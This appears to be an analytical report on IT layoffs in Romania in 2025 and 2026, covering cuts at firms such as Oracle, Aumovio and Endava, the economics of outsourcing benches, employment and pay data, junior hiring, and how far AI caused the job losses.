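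Playtika, an Israeli maker of mobile games, announced on 14 January 2026 that it would cut 500 to 520 jobs worldwide, about 15% of its staff of 3,500. Its Romanian team was among those affected, but Eurofound's *Playtika, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) does not give a figure for the country. Playtika wanted to concentrate on fewer games, remove layers of management and rely more on AI and automation. Because it planned to reduce or end investment in some projects, a small foreign office could lose most of its jobs or almost none, depending on which games it works on. The worldwide 15% is therefore not a reliable estimate for Romania.

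Aumovio's cuts are larger than Oracle's but began in 2025. The company makes car electronics and split from the German supplier Continental that year. On 3 December it announced that it would cut between 641 and 1,000 Romanian jobs by the end of 2026. Eurofound's *Aumovio, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025) lists at least 288 in Iași, 236 in Timișoara and 117 in Sibiu, which add up to the lower figure. The cuts cover all its activities in Romania, including the divisions for displays and controls, braking and safety, vehicle networks and self-driving.

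Aumovio attributed the cuts to a global plan to optimise operations and change strategy, an explanation too general to show much about the cause. Eurofound classifies the case under computer programming, even though the company's products go into cars. The same record lists a workforce of 1,803 at the end of 2024, but that number probably covers only one of several legal entities. It therefore isn't a reliable basis for calculating the share of jobs cut, which would be between 36% and 55% if the number covered the whole Romanian operation.

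Aumovio's severance was lower than Oracle's, at one to six salaries depending on length of service, plus one or two more for employees over 50 or in vulnerable groups. But a collective agreement entitles Aumovio's employees to these payments. Oracle, where the union was still asking for a first meeting, set the terms itself and could offer less next time.

### The cases together

Between January and October 2026, only two of these employers, Oracle (526 jobs) and eMAG (300), announced cuts with a known number for Romania. Their total of 826 is a third of the 2,500 that the press reported in October. Adding Aumovio, whose departures run through 2026, raises the total to between 1,467 and 1,826, and adding Oracle's first round raises it to between 1,871 and 2,230. Even this generous count is at least 270 short of 2,500, so Playtika's Romanian team and other employers must make up the difference.

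The generous count also includes cuts that may not be IT jobs lost in 2026. Of these cases, only Oracle's June cut has a figure for Romania that clearly belongs to both the industry and the year. The table adds Endava, an outsourcing firm whose November round of cuts came after the October figure. The table is not a complete list of the year's cuts.

| Firm | Announced | Jobs in Romania | Type of work | Stated reason | Source |
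|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, first round | 6 November 2025 | 404 | Software development, technical support and consulting (description of the worldwide round) | Shift of resources to cloud services, infrastructure and AI | Eurofound |
| Aumovio | 3 December 2025 | 641 to 1,000, by the end of 2026 | Engineering for car electronics, among all local activities | Global plan to optimise operations and change strategy | Eurofound |
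| Playtika | 14 January 2026 | Not published (500 to 520 worldwide) | Mobile games | Fewer projects, fewer management layers, more AI and automation | Eurofound |
| eMAG | First half of 2026 (recorded dates conflict) | About 300 | Showrooms and content processing | Weaker consumer spending | Eurofound |
| Oracle, second round | 25 June 2026 | About 526 | Engineering, customer-facing, support and back-office roles | Review of team structures to remove overlap | Eurofound; type of work from HRKatha |
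| Endava | Reported 13 November 2026 | About 300 | Software services for clients | Restructuring | Negrea |

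## Endava and outsourcing staff without projects

Endava is an outsourcing firm, so it needs a paying project for every programmer. In November 2026, it was preparing to cut about 300 jobs in Romania, reportedly because it had no client projects for those employees.

When the firm bills by the hour, it earns the difference between its hourly rate and the cost of employing the programmer, but only for the hours a client buys. It still pays the programmer for the other hours.

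### Why firms keep a bench

An outsourcing firm's bench is the employees it pays who aren't assigned to a client project. Some bench time is unavoidable, since one project seldom ends on the day another starts. Firms also keep people free on purpose, because hiring an experienced programmer can take months and a client with a new budget may want a team in weeks.

The cost of a bench depends on the firm's margin. Suppose a programmer brings in EUR 5,600 a month when assigned to a project and costs EUR 4,000 in salary, office space and management with or without one. The firm gains EUR 1,600 from each working programmer and loses EUR 4,000 on each idle one, so it needs the profit from two and a half working programmers to cover one idle one. With 100 programmers, it makes EUR 132,000 a month if five are on the bench and EUR 76,000 if 15 are, and it loses money if 29 are.

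Those five people soon get a new project when demand is growing, but when orders stall they cost the firm money every month and become harder to place the longer they go without one. Some firms therefore limit the size of their bench. NTT Data Romania, based in Cluj, had decided to keep its bench below 5% of staff, Romania Journal reported in 2024, when the company was preparing layoffs. It linked the idle staff to changes among its car-industry clients.

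### A worked example of hourly billing

In another illustrative example, ten developers each work 160 hours a month for a client that pays EUR 35 an hour, which brings in EUR 56,000. If AI tools cut the hours needed for the same software by 20%, the client pays for 1,280 hours and monthly revenue falls by EUR 11,200 to EUR 44,800. The firm also has two developers without work.

The rate is realistic. Qualysoft Romania, an IT services firm, had a turnover of EUR 7.89 million in 2025 and ended the year with 119 engineers, according to Romania Insider's *Qualysoft Romania reports 54% increase in turnover in 2025* (2026). At 160 hours a month, turnover per engineer was between EUR 35 an hour, based on year-end staff, and EUR 41, based on the average for the year. The 20% figure is an assumption.

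To get back to EUR 56,000, the firm needs the client to order 25% more work or to pay EUR 43.75 an hour. The higher rate would be hard to get. In The Diplomat Bucharest's *Mihai Filip, OVES Enterprise*, the head of that Romanian outsourcing firm said that self-employed programmers in 2025 didn't dare raise their rates for fear of losing the project. The article also cites a forecast by the consultancy Accelerance that outsourcing rates in Eastern Europe would fall by up to 9%. If the rate in the example fell by the full 9%, the 1,280 hours would bring in EUR 40,768, barely more than the EUR 40,000 the ten developers cost.

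Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps the saving because the client pays an agreed sum for a finished result, here EUR 56,000 for a month's work, however many hours it takes.

| Contract and outcome | Revenue (EUR) | Staff cost (EUR) | Profit (EUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either contract, before AI | 56,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Hourly, 20% fewer hours, two developers on the bench | 44,800 | 40,000 | 4,800 |
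| Hourly, 20% fewer hours, two developers leave or join another project | 44,800 | 32,000 | 12,800 |
| Hourly, client orders 25% more work | 56,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Fixed price, 20% fewer hours, two developers on the bench | 56,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Fixed price, 20% fewer hours, two developers leave or join another project | 56,000 | 32,000 | 24,000 |

The fixed price protects the firm's income, but the two developers still have no work on this project. The firm profits from the saving only if it moves them elsewhere or lets them go. The firm also carries more risk. If the job takes 20% more hours than planned, it has to pay for two extra developers and its profit halves to EUR 8,000. The gain from AI may last only until the contract comes up for renewal, when the client can ask for a lower price.

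### The cuts of November 2026

The reports about Endava's staff without projects come from one person, the commentator Doru Șupeală. On 13 November he published what employees had reportedly heard at an online meeting, and news sites repeated it the same evening. Negrea and Munteanu (2026), in *Endava ar putea pierde circa 300 de angajați din România*, both rely on Șupeală, so they don't confirm each other. Munteanu's article, which carries a notice that it was made with the help of AI, adds that Endava had not announced when employees would leave or which cities were affected.

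According to Șupeală, about 600 people were on the bench, meaning they had no project. Many had been there for more than 12 months, and some for 18, because Endava struggled to find work that suited their specialisation and level of experience. About 300 people, or 7.5% of the Romanian staff, would leave in the following weeks. Endava had started individual talks but hadn't yet chosen everyone who would go. It wanted to reduce the bench from about 5% of staff to under 2%.

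The problem had been building since May 2025, eighteen months before November 2026. Endava was still expanding its offices in September 2025, when it leased another 2,400 square metres in Iași, where it had more than 700 staff, according to CIJ Europe's *Endava expands its office space to 5,500 sqm in Palas Iași* (2025).

Employees could sign an agreement to end their contract and receive a standard two salaries, or more if they had long service or good results. If they refused, Endava would abolish their post. The Labour Code requires a real and serious cause for abolishing a post, and any severance then depends on the law and the collective agreement. Munteanu notes that Endava has collective agreements in Romania, but their severance terms are not public.

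Whether an employee does better by accepting the standard offer of two months' salary depends partly on how many colleagues refuse it. If only a few do, Endava can dismiss them individually with about a month's notice, which is worth less than the offer. If it has to dismiss 30 or more within 30 days, it must follow the slower procedure for collective dismissals. Even if Endava had notified the authorities on 13 November, these employees would have stayed on the payroll until about mid-January 2027. They would have earned roughly two months' pay, as much as the standard offer, plus any severance.

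A law firm warned in StartupCafe's *Concedieri în România* (2026) that employers that rush a restructuring risk fines of up to 50,000 lei. That is little more than three average monthly salaries in the industry, so the threat of a court annulling the dismissals probably matters more. Endava still had 487 active job postings worldwide in 2026, according to Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at Endava?* (2026). A company can have vacancies and idle staff at the same time if the skills don't match, but a dismissed employee who fits one of the vacancies could argue that Endava had no real reason to abolish their old job.

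Endava's severance offer of two salaries is modest next to the three to 12 that Oracle reportedly paid. It also costs much less than keeping staff without projects. At the industry's average salary of 15,000 lei, paying two salaries to 300 people costs 9 million lei, which Endava would recover in two months of saved wages. Employing them for another year would cost 54 million.

### The size of the bench

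The reported numbers can't all describe Romania. If 300 people are 7.5% of Endava's Romanian staff, the company has 4,000 employees there. A bench (staff without projects) of 600 would then be 15% of the staff, three times the reported 5%. A bench of 5% would be 200 people, fewer than the 300 due to leave.

The 5% is most likely a worldwide figure. Endava had 11,225 employees at the end of March 2026, according to Endava (2026), and 600 is 5.3% of that. The target of less than 2% is also consistent with a worldwide figure. If 300 people on the bench left the company, the other 300 would be 2.7% of the worldwide staff, and Endava would have to find projects for about 80 of them to get below 2%.

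But if 5% is the worldwide share, the 600 people are probably the worldwide bench too. Otherwise Endava would have almost nobody idle in any other country, which is hard to believe. If the 600 are spread worldwide, the number on the Romanian bench is unknown, and 15% is too high. The press accounts attribute the 600 only to "the company", so the conflict remains unresolved.

The base of 4,000 is also doubtful. Romania Insider (2025) reported that Endava cut employment by 1,000 in 2024, to 3,333. Endava's latest annual report, *Form 20-F* (2025), which Munteanu cites, lists about 3,289 people delivering services in Romania in June 2025. About nine in ten Endava employees worldwide deliver services, so the Romanian total including support staff would have been around 3,600. The 300 departures would be 8.3% of that.

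Endava could have reached 4,000 by hiring several hundred people after June 2025. Negrea describes strong growth in the Romanian workforce before the restructuring, but Endava's worldwide headcount fell slightly between June 2025 and March 2026. Unless Endava was moving work to Romania from other countries, the lower base is more plausible.

### Revenue, headcount and AI

Endava hired for a market that then stopped growing. It had 1,000 employees in Romania in January 2014, according to Eurofound. Its worldwide staff grew by about a third in each of the years to June 2021 and June 2022, reaching 11,853, according to Stock Analysis' *Endava plc (FRA:2Y5)* (2025). Headcount then stayed near 12,000 for two years before falling to 11,479 in June 2025. Logos Press' *Endava's profit in Moldova more than halved in 2025* (2026) reported that average staff in neighbouring Moldova also fell, from 969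 in 2024 to 853 in 2025.

Endava (2025) reported revenue of £772.3 million for the financial year to June 2025, up 4.3% from the year before, and gave a first forecast of £750 million to £765 million for the following year. By May 2026 the company had lowered this to about £722 million to £726 million. At roughly £67,000 of revenue per employee, the difference between the two forecasts equals a year's billing for about 500 people. The calculation is crude, but it shows how a forecasting error of under 5% can leave hundreds of people without a project.

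The results for January to March 2026 show the same gap between staff and orders. Revenue fell by 8.4% from a year earlier, to £178.5 million, while headcount fell by only 1.2%. Direct costs rose by 3.8%, and gross profit dropped from £53.6 million to £33.2 million. An increase in staff without projects would have this effect, but so would pay rises or lower prices.

John Cotterell, then the chief executive, said in those results that demand was uneven, contracts took longer to agree and clients were examining technology spending more closely. He presented AI as a source of growth. Revenue that Endava calls AI-driven had risen in a year from about £10 million to £27 million a quarter, or from 5% to 15% of the total. All other revenue therefore fell by about 18%. Some of this shift may be relabelling, if Endava now counts work for existing clients as AI-driven.

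Cotterell had been less upbeat in November 2025, when he told investors in Endava's *DAVA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the company was dealing with the challenges of changing its business models and the way it delivers work. Endava mostly charges for staff time, so its new business models probably include more contracts priced by result.

Endava's financial figures for the nine months to March 2026 are unreliable, and the company has withdrawn them. EconoTimes' *Endava Expects Fiscal 2026 Restatement After Missing Annual Report Deadline* (2026) describes agreements with companies that were both customers and suppliers of Endava. Some of the agreements had no economic substance, and in others the two sides had negotiated the buying and selling as a single deal. Endava expects to adjust revenue by 2% to 4% of the previous year's total, or about £15 million to £31 million. If the full amount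 is subtracted from revenue for the nine months, revenue fell by 10% to 13%, not the 7.6% first reported. In that case, demand for Endava's programmers was weaker than it seemed, which makes a large number of staff without projects less surprising.

The accounting problems also gave Endava a reason unrelated to AI to save money quickly. Its finance chief resigned in October, it missed the 2 November deadline for its annual report, and it was discussing with lenders whether the errors had affected its compliance with its credit terms. At the average Romanian IT salary, 600 idle employees cost about £4.6 million a quarter, more than Endava's adjusted pre-tax profit for January to March, which was £3.2 million before any correction for the errors.

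### The EndavaX recruits

According to Șupeală, some of the people due to leave are young recruits hired through Endava's EndavaX programme, though it is unclear how many. Their inclusion suggests that the cut isn't only meant to remove expensive senior staff.

Hourly billing makes beginners hard to place, because the client pays even for the hours a junior spends learning and may insist on experienced people for the same budget. In a growing market, the firm can afford to train recruits for a few months because it will soon have projects for them. Recruits who don't get a project gain no client experience, which makes them even harder to place on the next one. A recruit who joined in late 2025 and never got a project could leave after a year without having done any client work.

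Under a fixed-price contract, the firm decides who does the work, so it has more freedom to use juniors, but it also pays for the extra hours they need. If AI tools can handle the simple tasks that usually go to beginners, the firm has little financial reason to give those tasks to a junior under either type of contract.

### Other outsourcing firms

Endava's difficulties are part of a longer correction. The ten largest IT companies in Romania added 2,600 employees in 2022 and lost about 2,000 in 2023, according to Romania Insider's *Most of Romania's largest IT employers cut their workforce in 2023* (2024). Adrian Dinu, founder of the software company Creasoft, said at the time that the firms in trouble worked as contractors for foreign companies and had no products of their own. In July 2026, Barză described a complete reversal after more than 20 years of steady hiring in the industry.

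There is little evidence on other outsourcing firms in 2026, because many publish staff numbers only in their annual accounts, and the latest accounts are for 2025. Some firms grew that year. Qualysoft Romania increased its team by about 45%, or roughly 37 engineers. Amdaris Romania, the Timișoara centre of a British software group, raised its turnover by 18.2% to 78.1 million lei, according to Craciun's *Amdaris Romania Reports 18.2% Higher Turnover Of RON78.1M For 2025*. These firms show that clients were still buying outsourced work, but they are too small to absorb many people from Endava. It would take about eight firms hiring as many engineers as Qualysoft did to employ the 300.

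The Diplomat Bucharest reported in 2025 that large corporations were increasingly bringing development teams in-house to control costs. Worldpay, an American payment processor, took over a Bucharest software centre from Endava about six years ago. The centre added 77 people in 2025, bringing its staff to 333, according to ZF Corporate's *Centrul de software din Bucureşti al procesatorului de plăţi Worldpay*. Payments is Endava's largest line of business, at 23% of revenue in early 2026. When a client like Worldpay builds its own team in Bucharest, the jobs can stay in Romania even though the outsourcing firm loses the work.

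## Employment figures, job advertisements and surveys

The number of people working for Romanian IT companies rose in 2024 and seems to have changed little in 2025. It is not yet known whether it fell in 2026, because most companies won't publish their accounts for that year until 2027. Job advertisements and employer surveys suggest that companies have become reluctant to hire junior staff.

### Employees of IT companies

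| Year | Employees of IT companies | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 200,629 | |
| 2023 | 190,152 | −10,477 |
| 2024 | 195,929 | +5,777 |
| 2025 | About 197,200 (estimate) | +1,285 |

The growth in 2024 made up for just over half of the jobs lost in 2023. Corina Vasile, the executive director of ANIS, said that the industry "continued to invest, hire and export", according to Outsourcing Today's *IT&C remains key economic engine in Romania with 6.67% of GDP*. The headcount supports her claim about hiring. The estimate for 2025 is the 2024 total plus the net gain calculated by ZF Corporate. It is crude because ZF Corporate analysed about 25,000 companies, a little over half of the industry's firms.

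Annual accounts can also understate a decline that comes late in the year, because Romanian companies report their average number of employees over the year. A company with 100 employees until the end of September and 80 from October has an average of 95. Its accounts show a loss of five jobs instead of 20, and the other 15 appear in the next year's average. Oracle's first round of cuts ended around the turn of the year, so nearly all of it would appear in the figures for 2026.

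Eurostat's figures for information and communications, a wider sector that also includes telecommunications, publishing and broadcasting, look worse. Employment there fell from 211,700 to 200,500 in September 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Employment* (2026), which republishes the Eurostat data. The drop was 5.3%, presumably within one quarter. The number of employees across the Romanian economy fell by 1.2% in the same quarter, the joint steepest decline in the EU, according to Gaginsky's *Romania reported the most severe decline in the number of employees*.

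A loss of 11,200 jobs in three months would be larger than the IT companies' loss in all of 2023. Yearly averages may hide some of the loss, and some of it may have been in telecommunications or the media. But the figure for the sector's total employment is also doubtful. IT companies alone had nearly 196,000 employees in 2024, and telecommunications companies had roughly another 30,000 even without their call centres, so the wider sector should have had more than 225,000. The two sources differ by 25,000 on the sector's size, so a quarterly change of 11,200 in one of them is weak evidence.

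Both series stop before the cuts of 2026. If the 2,500 jobs in the October figure were the only change that year, IT companies would end 2026 with about 194,700 employees, still more than in 2023. A fall in hiring could matter more. If IT companies lost as many jobs as in 2025 but hired a quarter fewer people, employment would drop by about 1,800 even with no additional layoffs.

The rest of the economy did worse than IT in 2025. The average number of employees in Romania rose by 88,200 in 2024, to 5,453,200, according to the official release carried by România TV (2025). But during 2025, the number of active employment contracts fell by 249,374, or 3.7%, to 6,477,997, Marin (2026) reported in *Câți angajați sunt oficial în România*. Contracts outnumber employees because one person can have several.

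Trading Economics' *Romania Employment Rate* lists 5,116,600 employed people in April 2026. This is almost certainly a narrower monthly count than the 2024 total, so the apparent loss of more than 300,000 since 2024 is not reliable evidence of a fall in employment. The April figure is lower than the number of employees in 2024, even though "employed people" should also include the self-employed.

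### IT specialists by occupation

Eurostat also counts IT specialists by occupation, whichever industry employs them. It defines them as people who can develop, operate and maintain IT and communications systems and whose job mainly consists of this work (Hurley, Sostero and colleagues, 2026, *IT sector in focus*). The count therefore includes a programmer at a Romanian bank but not an accountant at Oracle.

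The EU had 10.3 million ICT specialists in 2024, 81% more than in 2011, an average increase of about 4.7% a year. Growth slowed to 2.6% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025*. In Romania, ICT specialists made up 2.7% of everyone in work that year, the second-lowest share in the EU after Greece. The share had been 2.8% in 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Rising share of ICT specialists among employed people*.

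A decline would be a break with the past. Nistor (2025), the chief economist of Banca Transilvania, calculated that the number of specialists in Romania had grown by more than 58% in a decade. But it isn't clear that the number fell by much, if at all. *Romania*, an EU overview of digital skills (Kralj, 2026), gives a decrease of 3.6% for 2025, which matches a fall in the specialists' share from 2.8% to 2.7%. Both shares are rounded, so the true share could have fallen by 7%, from 2.85% to 2.65%, or stayed almost exactly at 2.75%.

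The occupational count also casts doubt on the figure of 250,000 specialists that ANIS gave Agerpres. Very roughly 7.5 to 8 million people work in Romania, including farmers and the self-employed. If 2.7% of them are IT specialists, that makes between 200,000 and 216,000.

### Dismissals across the economy

*Romania's layoff wave continues in 2025 after 50% surge in 2024* (Ernst, 2025) reports that total layoffs across all industries in Romania rose by about 50% in 2024, citing official data obtained by the news site Economedia. It lists IT, car making and manufacturing among the hardest-hit industries, but gives no figure for any of them.

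The IT industry's workforce grew that year despite the layoffs. The national employment agency played down the wider increase in layoffs, saying the numbers were in line with earlier years. Layoffs could have increased and still been in line with earlier years if 2023 had unusually few.

The agency's early forecasts were too low to give useful warning. It expected 3,105 people to lose their jobs between January and May 2025, although the Labour Inspectorate had already counted 2,285 layoffs in January alone. By the end of August, employers had completed 8,251 collective dismissals. The forecast presumably relied on notices that employers had already filed, so it would have missed cuts decided on in the spring.

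### The notices in Iași

By 24 July 2025, eight companies in Iași had notified the local labour inspectorate of nearly 1,500 planned dismissals, according to *Eight IT companies in Iasi have announced collective redundancies* (Eftene, 2025), a digest of articles in Ziare.com, Gândul and Presshub. Ziare.com reported in its headline that companies had dismissed 1,500 people, while Gândul reported in its headline that they had given official notice of 1,500 dismissals. Gândul's version fits the inspectorate's role, since employers have to notify it before they dismiss anyone.

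In the first eight months of 2025, employers across Romania completed about 48 dismissals for every 100 they announced. At that rate, roughly 720 people in Iași would have lost their jobs through collective dismissal. The true number could be quite different, because one large employer, such as Amazon's development centre, can easily change the rate in a single city.

Even 720 is a large number for Iași, about as many people as Endava employed there that September. Some of the dismissed programmers may well have found work with companies that were still expanding. The digest attributes the cuts to automation, AI and the troubles of the European car industry, which also affected Continental and the car-parts maker Preh, but it gives no breakdown of the 1,500 by cause.

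### Job advertisements and vacancies

Employers posted nearly 50,000 jobs on the recruitment site eJobs in the first months of 2026, about 10% fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to Secunda TV (2026). But insurance companies doubled their postings to 4,600, and banks and other financial companies increased theirs by 58%, to almost 7,000.

Outside insurance and finance, postings fell by about a fifth, from roughly 49,000 to 38,000. That figure includes IT, though the decline in IT itself may have been larger or smaller. Stiripesurse.ro's *Number of jobs posted by Romanian employees down by almost 10%* reported that Bucharest had the most postings and Brașov the second most, ahead of the IT centres of Cluj-Napoca and Iași. This ranking is weak evidence about IT hiring because the postings include jobs for shop assistants and drivers as well as programmers.

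Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. An outsourcing firm may advertise a post before it has won the contract, so that it has candidates ready, and a company can fill a senior job through a recruiter or an employee's recommendation without advertising it.

Job vacancies also fell in the official survey. Romania had an average of 31,000 in 2025, about 5,000 fewer than in 2024, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *INS*. Bucharest and its surroundings lost 1,300 and the West region, which includes Timișoara, lost 1,000, together nearly half of the decline. Both regions depend more than most on IT, but they also have many other employers, so this only suggests a link to IT. By March 2026 the national number had fallen further, to 28,261, according to Trading Economics.

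None of these sources gives the number of IT vacancies in 2026. The best evidence on IT specifically comes from eJobs, which described a contraction in hiring in the first half of the year, and from Bellu, who wrote in *Ziarul Financiar* of a hiring slowdown and restructuring at some companies. Both accounts draw on eJobs, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### Pay

IT still paid more than any other field in the first half of 2026. *IT tops sectors in Romania with highest salaries despite layoffs* (Dumitrescu, 2026) gives the average as 8,000 lei a month after tax, 5% more than a year earlier, based on data from Salario, eJobs's salary comparison service. Oil and gas came second with 7,000 lei, followed by research and development with 6,800.

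The official average is much higher. In February 2026, employees in programming and IT consultancy took home an average of 12,952 lei, compared with 5,557 lei across the economy, according to Agerpres' *INS* (2026). The industry's average gross salary of 15,000 lei in 2024 would have been about 9,000 lei after tax at the current national ratio of net to gross pay. Salario's IT category presumably includes lower-paid work such as technical support, and the February figure may include annual bonuses. All the sources place IT at the top for pay, but their figures differ widely.

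Pay that rose by 5% still fell in real terms. eJobs noted that most rises were well below inflation, so purchasing power had fallen even in the fields with the largest increases.

Average pay can go up even when nobody gets a rise. A team of eight experienced programmers on 9,000 lei and two juniors on 4,000 lei has an average salary of 8,000 lei. If one junior leaves and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to 8,444 lei, an increase of 5.6%. This could explain the increase in Salario's data despite the frozen salaries that Barză described in July. High average pay is therefore poor evidence of a healthy market for people trying to enter the profession.

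### What employers told ANIS

ANIS surveyed its member companies about their business in August and September 2025. The survey therefore collects the views of only some employers. ANIS has over 150 members, according to Agerpres, in an industry of about 45,000 companies.

In Outsourcing Today's *ANIS Sentiment Survey 2025*, 54% of the companies that answered had kept their headcount the same, 31% had expanded and 15% had shrunk. The published summary doesn't give the number of respondents, but its percentages, with one exception, match whole numbers of companies out of 39, which suggests that 39 may have answered. If 39 companies answered, 21 had kept their headcount, 12 had expanded and six had shrunk, and two different answers would change a result by about five percentage points.

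The survey can't show whether total employment rose, because it counts every company equally, however many jobs each one added or cut. If the 12 growing companies each hired ten people and the six shrinking ones each lost 50, total employment would fall by 180.

Revenue had risen at 65% of the surveyed companies over the previous 12 months, but only 31% had expanded their teams. At least a third of the companies were therefore earning more without employing more people. Higher prices, more work from the same staff or greater use of subcontractors could explain part of this.

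In the survey, 64% of companies named tax and legislative changes as a barrier to development, 59% named smaller client budgets, and 59% named rising costs. Employers have an interest in stressing taxes because the survey was also a way to tell the government what they wanted. They have less to gain from reporting that clients were spending less, so that answer is more credible.

The survey came before both of Oracle's cuts and more than a year before the November round at Endava. ANIS does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. A survey of IT employees would be at least as useful, because employers don't know how many applications a dismissed programmer sends before finding work, or how many people accept lower pay. There seems to be no such survey for 2026 either.

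### Fewer openings for juniors

In the ANIS survey, 31% of companies had reduced junior roles, about twice the share that had reduced their total headcount. So at least half of the companies that cut junior roles hadn't shrunk overall, which is consistent with 44% of companies saying they were hiring for advanced skills.

Employers elsewhere in the EU also want experienced people. In 2024, 57% of companies with IT vacancies had trouble filling them. Hurley and colleagues found that shortages were especially severe in senior posts and in specialised work on cybersecurity, AI and cloud computing. A city can have too few IT specialists and still have more graduates than first jobs for them.

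By October 2026, ANIS was alarmed about junior hiring. Capital's *Piața muncii are nevoie de tineri*, which draws on Vasile's interview with Economedia, described a collapse, but no published count of junior posts in Romania supports so strong a word. There is much better evidence that junior hiring fell than of how far it fell. Barză reported poor prospects for beginners in July, and some of the people due to leave Endava in November were recruits from its own training programme. Layoff tallies can't show how far hiring fell, because they leave out graduates who never get a first job.

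Vasile said in October that the industry would keep growing, though probably more slowly, and that news of layoffs would continue. Vasile also expected some jobs to disappear and others to appear, with opportunities moving towards AI and cybersecurity. That kind of turnover happens in almost any year, including 2025, when thousands of jobs came and went and the total hardly changed. A more useful forecast would estimate how many jobs of each type to expect, and whether a tester or a junior web developer could realistically move into the new ones.

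She also expects growth in the industry's business more than in its headcount, and the ANIS survey suggests that many companies can increase their turnover without hiring.

### Vouchers for hiring juniors

Vasile proposed that the state share the cost of hiring juniors by giving companies vouchers. Capital presented this as a request for help after the government ended the industry's tax exemption.

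The best argument for a voucher is that companies have too little reason to train beginners. A firm that spends a year teaching a graduate pays for the mistakes and for the time of the senior colleague who corrects them. A competitor can then hire the trained programmer by offering a slightly higher salary. Every company would like experienced staff in five years but would rather another company trained them. Hourly billing makes this worse. A voucher would cover part of the training cost that the firm otherwise bears.

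Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania sees record unemployment among young people* that unemployment among young Romanians had reached a record by early 2026, although overall unemployment was close to the European average. Long spells without work can damage a career at its start, and an IT graduate's skills may be out of date after two years in an unrelated job.

The main objection is that the state would pay for many people whom companies would have hired anyway. Suppose a voucher is worth 2,000 lei a month for a year, or 24,000 lei per junior, and companies hire 1,000 juniors with the scheme but would have hired 800 without it. The state would spend 24 million lei to get 200 extra jobs, or 120,000 lei per extra job.

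Taxes would return some of that. If a junior earns 7,000 lei gross, the state receives about 2,800 lei a month in tax and social contributions, which is more than the voucher costs. But the state gains that revenue only from people who would otherwise have been out of work. With these numbers, they would have to make up about seven in ten of the subsidised juniors for the scheme to pay for itself, and in the example they make up two in ten at most.

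The government could pay only for juniors hired above the previous year's number. If companies had hired 800 the year before, the same 200 extra jobs would cost 4.8 million lei. However, this would favour firms that had stopped hiring beginners during the slowdown over those that had continued. Some companies would also replace slightly more experienced employees with subsidised juniors, unless the rules prevented it.

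A voucher works best when cost is what stops a company from hiring. Endava reportedly had new recruits it could not place on a project. If clients refuse to have beginners on their teams, or there is no project for them, a voucher mostly pays for idle time. Some of those who do gain experience will leave the country, and Nistor names the loss of talent abroad as a limit on the growth of Romania's IT workforce.

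Asking taxpayers to subsidise the country's best-paid industry is also awkward when young people in other fields have the same trouble finding a first job. ANIS's members would receive the vouchers, so its support is weak evidence that they are good value. According to Popa (2026), in *Reprezentanta companiilor de IT, apel către stat*, Vasile said a month before the October interview that in the government's place she would first cut public spending and collect more of the taxes owed, to have more money for encouraging innovation. That is compatible with supporting the vouchers if the savings come first. Before the state commits to a national scheme, a small trial that allocates vouchers among applicants by lottery would show how many additional juniors companies hire because of them.

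## How far AI caused the cuts

There is no public evidence that AI had taken over the work of the people who lost IT jobs in Romania in 2026. The clearest link between AI and the cuts is financial. Oracle was borrowing heavily to build data centres while it reduced its staff. AI may also have reduced hiring, which layoff counts don't include. But most of Romania's largest IT employers had already shrunk in 2023, when few companies used AI to write software.

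### Four meanings of "AI-driven"

People who call a job cut "AI-driven" may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI now does the work | The employer names the tasks, and the same work gets done with fewer people |
| Financing | The employer cuts pay costs to help fund AI investment | AI spending rises, cash is short, and the savings are large enough to matter |
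| Lower orders | Clients buy less because they expect AI to do the work | Clients order fewer hours and give AI as the reason, while their total technology spending holds up |
| Pretext | AI is a convenient reason for a cut made on other grounds | Sales were falling, the plan is older than the AI tools, or the employer soon hires for the same work |

Several of these explanations can apply to one announcement. Suppose a company replaces 20 testers with an AI tool, dismisses another 50 because it has lost a client, and tells investors that AI made all 70 jobs unnecessary. Replacement explains 20 of the cuts, and AI is a pretext for the other 50.

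### Employers' stated reasons

American employers gave AI as the reason for 121,401 of the job cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026, about 20% of the 617,189 total reported in EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). Both counts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and cover every industry. The table adds November, with the total from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) and the AI count from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The 2025 AI count is from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

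| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| January to October 2026 | 617,189 | 121,401 | 19.7% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |

The share of cuts that employers attributed to AI rose partly because they announced only half as many cuts for other reasons as in 2025. Nearly half of that drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92%. Even without government jobs, the share would have risen from about 6% to 21%.

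The number of cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. November's count was more than 16 times October's, so October's was at most about 1,300, or 3% of all cuts that month. A few large announcements can move the count even when AI's abilities have barely changed, and some concern cuts planned for years ahead. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030.

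An employer's stated reason for job cuts is weak evidence of their cause because employers choose it with an audience in mind. Investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its sales are disappointing. A company that sells AI products also has an interest in saying that AI works in its own offices. Employers can also give several reasons at once. According to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025), the Dutch bank ING said nearly 1,000 jobs were at risk from "digitalization, AI" and other changes, which doesn't show how many were at risk because of AI.

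Some employers attribute job cuts to AI before it has taken over the work. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly half of its staff, and described the move as a bet on AI changing productivity. The bet may prove right, but the cuts are weak evidence of what AI could do at the time.

The count could also be too low, since an employer may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering its staff. If companies have become more willing to mention it, as Bloomberg Government's headline suggests, the count would rise even if AI's real effect stayed the same.

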